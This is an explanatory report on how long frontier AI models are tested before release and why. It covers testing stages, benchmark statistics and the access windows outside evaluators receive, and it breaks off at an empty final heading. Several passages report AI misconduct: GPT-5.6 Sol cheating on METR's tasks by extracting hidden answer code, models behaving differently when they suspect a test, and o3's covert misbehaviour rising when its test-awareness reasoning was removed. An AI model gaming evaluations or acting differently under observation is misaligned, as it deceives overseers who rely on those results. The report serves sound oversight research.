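# Evaluation and pre-deployment testing time in the AI model development cycle

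## Where testing sits in the model cycle

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. Before the public can use one, the company that built it tests what it can do and how it behaves, often with help from outside specialists. These tests, called pre-deployment evaluation, look most closely at serious dangers, such as the model helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Engineers fix faults and add protections against misuse. The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model, to whom and in what form.

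How long testing should last became a political question in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for developers to take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and for outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines legislation that includes speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI. How much a week of testing delays development under such rules depends on which other work has to wait for it.

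### One cycle from start to finish

The model cycle runs from research and training through testing to use, and work on the next model then draws on this one. In the research stage, staff run small experiments on model designs, data and training methods, and choose which to use in a large training run. In pretraining, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated from 38 large language models that training time at the frontier has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The group also calculated that a run of more than about nine months is not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

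Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Testers can evaluate a checkpoint while training continues.

Post-training is all training after the large initial run. It turns a predictor of text into an assistant and shapes its skills and behaviour. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score.

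Evaluation comes next. Some tests are sets of questions that a computer marks. Human uplift studies are among the slowest tests. They measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing people who use it with people who don't. Testers also spend time on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or extra training to get a model to show its full ability, because a low score may reflect a poor test rather than a weak model.

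Developers report the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, is more than 240 pages long. It includes results from a "helpful only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test in areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. An evaluator's testing window is the period before release when it has access to the model.

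Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or harmful behaviour. Developers train some into the model, such as a habit of refusing dangerous requests, and add others outside it, such as classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes two versions of a model with the same weights. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners and Fable 5 to everyone, adding classifiers to Fable 5 that detect topics such as cybersecurity and biology and pass those requests to an older, weaker model. Because such classifiers do not change the weights, engineers can build them while others are still training or testing the model.

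The developer's staff and systems may start using the model well before customers do, which is called internal deployment. Public release comes later, if at all. The release lag is the time from the end of training to public availability. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. Meanwhile, research on the next model has begun. Researchers use the new model to write code and run experiments, and its output can become training data for its successor. For example, Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on synthetic data from other models.

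In practice, these stages overlap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR, lists evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

The developers' own diagrams have changed too. A chart in OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) has four phases: design and pretraining, post-training, pre-deployment evaluations, and monitoring after deployment. A year later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, each with its own protections. In the newer scheme, use inside the company is a separate stage.

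### Release and internal use are different events

The date when a developer's own researchers can start using a model matters more for the speed of AI development than the release date, though public discussion tends to date models from release. The two dates can be far apart.

Mythos Preview is a well-documented case. After early signs in training pointed to very strong abilities, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review to check that the model would not damage its internal systems. It was the first time the company had arranged such a review before opening a model to wide internal use. An early version passed, and staff could use it from 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April, and described a release to a small number of partners for cyber defence, with no release to the general public. The six weeks do not measure testing time alone, because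 in that period Anthropic also found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems, and restricted the release for that reason. Anthropic's researchers had access to the model throughout those six weeks.

Testing before release therefore need not slow the next model. It can do so indirectly if it takes up people and chips that would otherwise be used for the successor, or if a long delay costs the company revenue it needed for the next training run. A developer with enough resources can run the tests and the new research at the same time.

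Testing before internal use, unlike testing before release, keeps the new model from the people building its successor. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The developer loses the difference between the help the new model would have given and the help the old one gives. That difference is small if AI does little of the research or successive models are similar, and large if AI does much of the research and successive models differ substantially. Amodei's proposed waiting period, a fixed minimum time before a developer may use a new model for a stated purpose, applies to internal use and not to release.

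*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the governance research centre GovAI, observes that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. It proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises a similar concern and warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

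There is also an argument that lengthening tests only before public release could do harm. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between a company's internal and public models makes it more likely that capabilities will outrun society's ability to understand them and react. It adds that the gap keeps useful tools from outside safety researchers and leaves the strongest models with fewer people. The argument is strongest when companies use models internally without testing them first. If a delay holds back internal use and public release equally, the gap need not grow.

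A compulsory test period can also apply during training. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) distinguishes between test periods that block external deployment, internal deployment, or the training of later checkpoints. The post's proposal is to block internal deployment but let developers continue training the same weights while a checkpoint is tested. annawang argues that blocking training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing and would let better algorithms accumulate unused, which could lead to a sudden jump later.

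OpenAI has moved partway towards gates of the third kind. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, regardless of its planned use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Pausing training delays the model directly, as does starting it late. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

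### How much time testing adds

In project planning, the critical path is the chain of steps that fixes the total duration, so that a delay in any of them delays the whole. A step off that path has some slack, and a delay to it costs nothing until the slack runs out. Testing usually lies partly on the path and partly off it. For any one event, such as public release, the accounting is:

added time = max(0, testing time − overlap) + time for repairs and retests

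Overlap here means the time when other necessary work runs alongside the tests. The formula uses "max(0, …)" because tests that finish before the other work does add no time and cannot bring the event forward.

Suppose a model undergoes three weeks of tests. Testers spend the first two weeks on an earlier checkpoint while their colleagues continue post-training, and the third on the finished model. If they find nothing to repair, the tests add one week to the development cycle, because the other two overlap with post-training. Without repairs, the same three weeks of tests could add anywhere from zero to three weeks, depending on how much they overlap with post-training.

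| Illustrative case | Testing | Overlap | Repairs and retests | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests come after training | 3 weeks | 0 | 0 | 3 weeks |
| Two weeks of tests run during post-training | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 0 | 1 week |
| Post-training outlasts the tests | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 0 | 0 |
| Two weeks overlap, and the tests reveal a fault | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |

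This kind of overlap has been common for some time. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the company as saying that, from early March, red teamers (testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses) had snapshots from different stages of training. That gave them more than two months before launch, much of it while the model was still changing.

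According to the same compilation, the checkpoints evaluators receive may differ meaningfully from the public model. Testing an earlier checkpoint saves time only to the extent that the results still hold for the final one, and a late round of post-training can add a skill or make the model less likely to refuse a request. Developers therefore keep some tests for the end. Anthropic took the results in its June system card from the final snapshots unless otherwise stated, so at least part of the testing remains on the critical path to release.

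Repairs are harder to plan because nobody knows how long they will take until the test results are in. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks and released for limited internal use. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model's alignment over long tasks and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. These repairs fall under the formula's second term, which began only after the first round of tests had ended.

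The time that testing adds also depends on which event it must precede. Before a public release, tests can overlap with plenty of other work, from classifiers to product design. Before internal use, they can overlap with much less, because staff can start using a raw version as soon as it runs. A week of tests that adds no delay when done alongside launch preparations may therefore add a full week if it has to come before internal use.

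### Why the stage weighs more as other work speeds up

Suppose a cycle consists of 22 weeks of other work followed by four weeks of testing. Testing takes up 4 of 26 weeks, or 15% of the cycle. If AI tools cut the other work to eight weeks and testing still takes four, testing's share rises to 4 of 12 weeks, or 33%.

In this example, the other work has become 2.75 times as fast, but the whole cycle is only about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the other work took no time, the four weeks of testing would remain, so the cycle could never run more than 6.5 times as fast as it did at first. Computer scientists know this limit, set by the part of a job that does not speed up, as Amdahl's law. As testing's share of the cycle grows, so does the temptation to cut it, because dropping one week of tests shortens the 26-week cycle by 4% but the 12-week cycle by 8%.

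Speeding up other development work also shortens its overlap with testing. In the three-week example, two weeks of tests ran alongside post-training, so testing added one week. If only half a week of post-training remained when testing began, the same tests would add two and a half weeks. Testers could start earlier to recover the time, but they would then be testing a checkpoint further from the final model.

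The evidence that the other stages are speeding up is mixed. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. This is the judgement of a chief executive who sees one company's internal data. Anthropic's system cards for Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June came nine weeks apart, which fits a fast pace but does not prove a nine-week cycle, since a developer can have several models in progress at once. By contrast, Epoch AI measured growth in training time, and a longer pretraining run makes four weeks of tests a smaller part of the whole cycle.

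Testing can speed up too. It would have to shrink from four weeks to about ten days to stay at 15% of the cycle if the other work fell from 22 weeks to eight.

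## What is tested, and what makes each test slow

Some tests already fit easily into ten days, but others cannot. A computer can mark thousands of exam questions overnight, while a laboratory trial with human volunteers lasts months. The table lists the main tests in roughly the order a developer runs them. The times are approximate, apply to a single checkpoint and exclude the work of creating the test.

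| Test | What goes in | What comes out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | Questions and short tasks with a marking scheme | Scores | Hours |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Tasks in biology, cyberattack and AI research | A judgement on whether the model has reached a danger threshold | Days to weeks |
| Long agent tasks | Projects that would take a person hours or days | Success rates by length of task | One to two weeks or more |
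| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' own scenarios and attacks | Ratings, written reports, attacks that worked | Days to weeks |
| Alignment audits | Situations that tempt the model to misbehave | Transcripts and rates of misbehaviour | A day to weeks |
| Human uplift studies | Volunteers, split into groups at random | The difference in performance between groups | Weeks to months |

### Benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests

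A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or short tasks that a program or another model grades. The items are independent, so thousands can run at once, and it is practical for developers to repeat the whole set on each new checkpoint. According to METR's September 2026 summary, Anthropic shared scores with METR on 212 benchmarks for a single model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

Dangerous-capability tests have the narrower purpose of establishing whether a model could give serious help with, say, a biological weapon. The result feeds into a decision under the developer's safety policy. In biology, testers often begin with a question set such as the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the research group SecureBio. Running the questions takes hours. But a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may score badly only because it refuses, so testers also need a version without the refusals, which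 engineers have to produce with separate post-training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside groups in biology and cybersecurity models both with and without safety measures. Running every test on both versions doubles the number of runs.

Extra training can take elicitation further. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI asked outside groups to review its methods and results because few of them have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. The review alone took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the final fine-tuning process.

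Cybersecurity tests are easier to mark. In a typical exercise, known as capture the flag, the tester hides a string of text inside a deliberately flawed computer system, and the model must break in and find it. A program can check the string instantly. Small exercises take minutes, but an attack across a simulated company network can take hours because the model must complete each step before attempting the next.

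Tests of AI research ability are the least settled of the three. For Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for ten business days. It ran a few of its own tests, including an open-ended research project with a written report and a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. It relied mainly on Anthropic's benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, and what METR already knew about earlier models. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) used similar evidence. METR concluded, mainly from the training contest and what Anthropic had told it, that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Interviews and questionnaires save time, but an evaluator that relies on them is partly assessing the developer's account of the model.

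### Long agent tasks

An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A scaffold is the software that connects the model to those tools and manages the steps. METR measures agents by their time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent completes with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

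To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's staff start by setting up the measurement, which for an unreleased model includes arranging access controls and debugging unfamiliar behaviour in the interface. They then do elicitation on a small practice set of tasks, choosing a scaffold and fixing failures unrelated to the model's ability. Next, they run each task in the main set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. These should finish in about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and staff restart the runs. Afterwards they check whether the model had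 a large enough budget of text to work with and whether it cheated, and several people review the suspicious cases. METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, and is trying to make it faster.

Running the model takes perhaps one day out of seven to fourteen, and more chips could save only part of that day. Most of the delay comes from people reading, finding out why something broke, and deciding whether a low score is real.

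Elicitation is hard to schedule because it has no natural end. A better prompt or tool might always raise the score further, so in practice the search often stops because of a deadline. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, build their own scaffolds or re-run failed tests. They note that evaluators can estimate performance from fewer samples if the developer reveals the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. This reduces the number of runs but not the time spent debugging.

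Reading transcripts for cheating can greatly change a result, as METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. Counting cheating as failure, as METR usually does, gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest figure is over 20 times the lowest, although only the treatment of the cheating runs differs. METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement.

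A program can flag runs that look suspicious, but METR still has people judge them. If two people each spend half an hour reading each of 100 flagged runs, the review takes 100 hours of work, which is about two and a half weeks for one person or two to three days for a team of five.

### Expert red-teaming and alignment audits

Red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the model's refusals or the classifiers around it. This test has to come late because red-teamers can't attack a classifier until engineers have finished it. It also has no clear stopping point. If ten people fail to break a safeguard in a week, other people might still break it, or the same people might with more time. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities.

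Experts can also probe what a model knows. For two 2025 releases, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to work through their own biological scenarios from start to finish with a version of the model that would answer anything. They scored how useful the model's guidance would be to an expert like themselves and to a novice. This is faster than recruiting novices and watching them, because each expert can finish a scenario alone and many can work at once. However, the experts have to guess how much the model would help a novice. Someone who already knows the technique can spot a bad step in the instructions, and may overrate how much the rest would help a beginner.

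In an alignment audit, auditors look for bad intentions or habits rather than dangerous skills. They invent situations in which misbehaviour would be tempting, such as a task the model cannot finish honestly, and record what the model does. Other models can now play the user and read much of the output. An audit can be short, as when Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Mythos Preview before wide internal use. Following up a worrying transcript takes longer, because auditors have to test variations of the situation to tell deception from confusion.

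More time does not fix every weakness of these audits. Some models recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and warned that further training might teach models to evade monitoring better instead of behaving better. METR thinks a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

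### Human uplift studies

An uplift study comes closest to measuring the danger itself. Researchers assign volunteers at random to work with or without the model. The slowest studies take place in a real laboratory, because handling living cells takes different skills from following written instructions.

The research organisation Active Site ran one of the largest such trials in biology between June and August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within the range of chance. The language-model group did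 somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

With so few people succeeding in either group, the trial could have missed a real effect. A standard formula gives the number of participants each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

participants per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

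Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% would require about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many participants in total as in Active Site's trial. The organisers could test them all at the same time if they found enough laboratories, supervisors and volunteers, but the cells would not grow any faster.

A trial like this also cannot keep up with new models. Its results appeared about half a year after the laboratory work ended, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A developer that wanted to release within weeks of training would have to rely on a trial of an older model and argue that the new one is not much more dangerous.

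Shorter designs exist for tasks done at a computer. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had an AI model, so the pilot measured the newer model's advantage over the older one, not over working without AI. This comparison is useful to a developer assessing a new model, but it would be much harder to make in biology, where eight hours is too short for most laboratory work.

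### How many runs are enough

Suppose that auditors run a model 300 times and it never misbehaves. The true rate of misbehaviour could still be above zero. If the chance of failure in each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

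By the statistical rule of three, 300 runs with no failures bound the failure rate at 1%, and 3,000 bound it at 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold requires ten times as many runs. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Even a failure-rate bound of 0.1% may be too loose for a widely used model. If a model carries out a million tasks a day, that rate means 1,000 failures daily.

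The time this takes depends on how many runs the tester can carry out at once. For n runs of equal length L, with k in parallel:

time = (n/k, rounded up) × L

If each run lasts eight hours, 3,000 runs total 24,000 hours. They take ten days with 100 in parallel and one day with 1,000. With all 3,000 in parallel they take eight hours, and adding chips cannot shorten that, because each step within a run depends on the one before. A test therefore takes at least as long as its longest task, which is three days or more if an agent has to wait three days for an experiment to finish.

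The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but real runs are not. Several may repeat the same task or share a prompt, scaffold or bug. If the 300 clean runs were 50 tasks attempted six times each, and the outcome depended entirely on the task, the auditors would have only 50 independent observations, and the bound would rise from 1% to 6%.

Most cases fall between the extremes. With m runs of each task, and a correlation r between runs of the same task, the number of independent runs that would give the same information about the average rate is roughly:

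effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

METR's data allow a rough estimate of r. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeded in half its runs on each mixed task, r would be about two thirds. At that correlation, 1,000 runs with six per task provide only as much information as about 230 independent runs.

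Adding new tasks therefore gives a tester more information than repeating old ones. It is also slower, because a computer can repeat a run overnight but a person has to write each new task. However many runs there are, the bound covers only situations like those in the test, so 3,000 clean runs are weak evidence of how the model will behave when customers use it in ways that no tester thought of.

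Testers also have to restart the count when the model changes. If auditors find a fault after 2,000 runs and engineers retrain the model to remove it, those runs don't count toward testing the new version. A second round should go faster because testers can reuse their scaffolds and most of their debugging, but they still have to do new runs and read the transcripts. After a small change, they may repeat only the tests it could plausibly have affected, which saves time but risks missing a side effect.

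Evaluators sometimes have to test an earlier version of a model than the one released. METR based its observations about Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and completed them on 23 September, almost seven weeks before it published them. Longer tests widen the gap between the tested and released versions, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly even within 20 business days.

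### When models outgrow the tests

A set of tasks is useful only if some models pass tasks that others fail. Once the best models pass almost every task, the set is saturated, and its scores can no longer separate a small improvement from a large one. As models improve, testing therefore takes longer, because people have to build harder tasks and those tasks take longer to run.

Most tasks in METR's original time-horizon test set took people eight hours or less. METR expanded the set, but in its February 2026 progress report it described even the larger version as nearly saturated. That month, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that Cotra, who works at METR, gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that the set has few very long tasks, and that METR had to estimate, not measure, how long many of them would take a person.

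Statistical choices matter more when there is little data. METR's March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions describes correcting a mistake in how the curve was fitted. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. In May, METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 used 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to quickly set an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit by testing alone. It relied on the general trend in AI progress and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic to judge that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several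 weeks.

Replacing saturated tasks is slow because someone has to calibrate the new ones. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A two-hour task takes one person an afternoon, but a 270-hour task would take nearly seven 40-hour weeks. Several people can attempt it at once, but each still needs the seven weeks, and some will fail or give up.

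The new tasks then go out of date. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the original plot showed the length of tasks that models could complete doubling every four months. At that rate, making the tasks eight times as long keeps the test useful for one more year. At the slower long-run rate that Cotra cites, a little under two doublings a year, it does so for a little over a year and a half. Either way, the human attempts needed for calibration take eight times as long.

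The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A test designer who adds tasks based only on human time may spend weeks on tasks that do not help distinguish between models.

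The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons of individual models were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for pre-deployment testing, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that particular model, and its horizon is less reliable than the trend across many models.

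A testing group can build and calibrate tasks long before a new model exists, so this work doesn't have to delay the release. But the group has to guess how capable the model will be. If the guess is too low, as it was for Mythos 5, the evaluator must either wait for harder tasks or accept weaker evidence.

METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set, Newsroom America reports. In one new task, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came out as "borderline above the bar", compared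 with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Tasks like these are harder to saturate, but they lack the main advantage of automated testing, which is fast grading. A program can check in seconds whether code works, but a researcher has to read a proposed test closely to judge whether it would measure anything. If that takes an hour, grading six attempts at each of 50 such tasks takes 300 hours of expert time for each new checkpoint.

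## How long outside evaluators get

Many outside evaluators get less than about a week and a half for all their work on an unreleased model, from setting up the tests to writing up the results. A team of five would need about that long just to do 300 hours of grading. Outside evaluators work by agreement with the developer, which decides when testing can start and which version of the model they see.

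Besides METR, AISI and SecureBio, two other organisations often test models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is AISI's American counterpart. Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception by AI models.

### The documented windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles access times that developers and evaluators published up to April 2026. Its author had Claude Opus 4.6 do the research, then spot-checked and corrected the entries, which mostly quote system cards and evaluators' reports. The table below lists the main access times and adds the ten business days that METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. The last column gives the approximate number of weekdays.

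| Model | Released | Evaluator | Documented window | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Up to 5 |
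| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR's summary: September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | 10 |

METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and finished on 9 September, three days before launch. Other testers had longer that year. Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the red teamers for GPT-4o started more than two months before its launch.

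The median window across the ten rows from 2025 and 2026 is about six working days. A trend across the whole table is hard to see because evaluators run different tests. METR's windows grew from about a week in early 2025 to three weeks that summer, and its two later ones in the table were about two weeks each. AISI's three windows were all short, and the most recent was the shortest.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so two weeks is just enough if nothing goes wrong. Three working days would be too short for that test but long enough to run automated benchmarks and try some known attacks.

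OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives 15 days for METR's work, while METR's report gives three weeks. METR may have counted analysis time that OpenAI left out, but neither source defines its figure.

### What a number of days leaves out

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Those eight days included six weekdays, one of them Good Friday. SecureBio had two checkpoints to assess, which left about three weekdays for each.

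An evaluator also has to finish early enough for the developer to act on the results. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release. AISI tested Opus 4.5 for eight days from 13 November, finishing only a few days before the launch on 24 November. If AISI had found a serious problem on the last day of testing, Anthropic would have had little time to fix it without postponing the launch.

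The length of a window also says little about how much work went into it. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks attacking GPT-5 with more than 70 experts. If 70 people worked full time for just two weeks, they would put in 700 working days, far more than a small non-profit could manage in the same period. (Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its team was not independent.)

Evaluators often test a version that customers never use. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI had an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, along with a version that had fewer restrictions. Even when evaluators test the final checkpoint, the model's name may not identify which version they tested. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna but kept the July versions in Codex, its coding tool, so customers were using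 two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table also omits every model for which nobody published a duration. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the kinds of access METR had but not how long it had them. The OpenAI system card for GPT-5.6 includes AISI's tests of the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, and Apollo Research's tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The unpublished windows could be longer or shorter than those in the table, so the table's median may not be typical of the industry.

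Contracts may explain some of the gaps. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements with outside assessors. Under these agreements, the terms themselves and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, and assessors need written approval before they publish anything based on those outputs. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the result.

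OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5, which METR described at the time as the only report on its website with that condition. They also had to approve its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the second review led to no changes in its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

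### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026 Apollo Research decided that it could not reach a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in the time available. Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and a second on Monday 26 January, then released the model on Thursday 5 February. Apollo therefore had at most eight weekdays with the second checkpoint before release, and it has indicated that its actual window was shorter.

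Apollo gave no formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time". Anthropic released the model on schedule or close to it, since their arrangement didn't make the release depend on Apollo's verdict.

Apollo explained the wider problem in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026). The written reasoning of several models, including Opus 4.6, included speculation that they were in a test. When such a model behaves well, an evaluator has to find out whether it would behave equally well if it believed the situation was real.

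Testing whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being evaluated takes a different kind of experiment from a standard audit. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the model o3. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators who can only send prompts and read replies cannot run this experiment, because they cannot edit the model's reasoning.

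More preparation before the window opens would help only partly. Apollo can build general tools in advance, but it can't know which signs of suspicion a new model will show, or in which situations, until it has the model. When a second checkpoint arrives two days after the first, Apollo also has to check whether its early observations still hold.

Without this assessment, Anthropic had no formal finding to consider from one of the few outside groups specialising in deception before it released Opus 4.6. The gap is not evidence that the model was dangerous. Other outside testing went ahead, and AISI had three working days while CAISI had a week.

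The schedule had also been tight four months earlier, when Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic acknowledged then that it had given "fairly short notice" and that the testers had worked with a "very rapid turnaround".

### The 20-business-day standard

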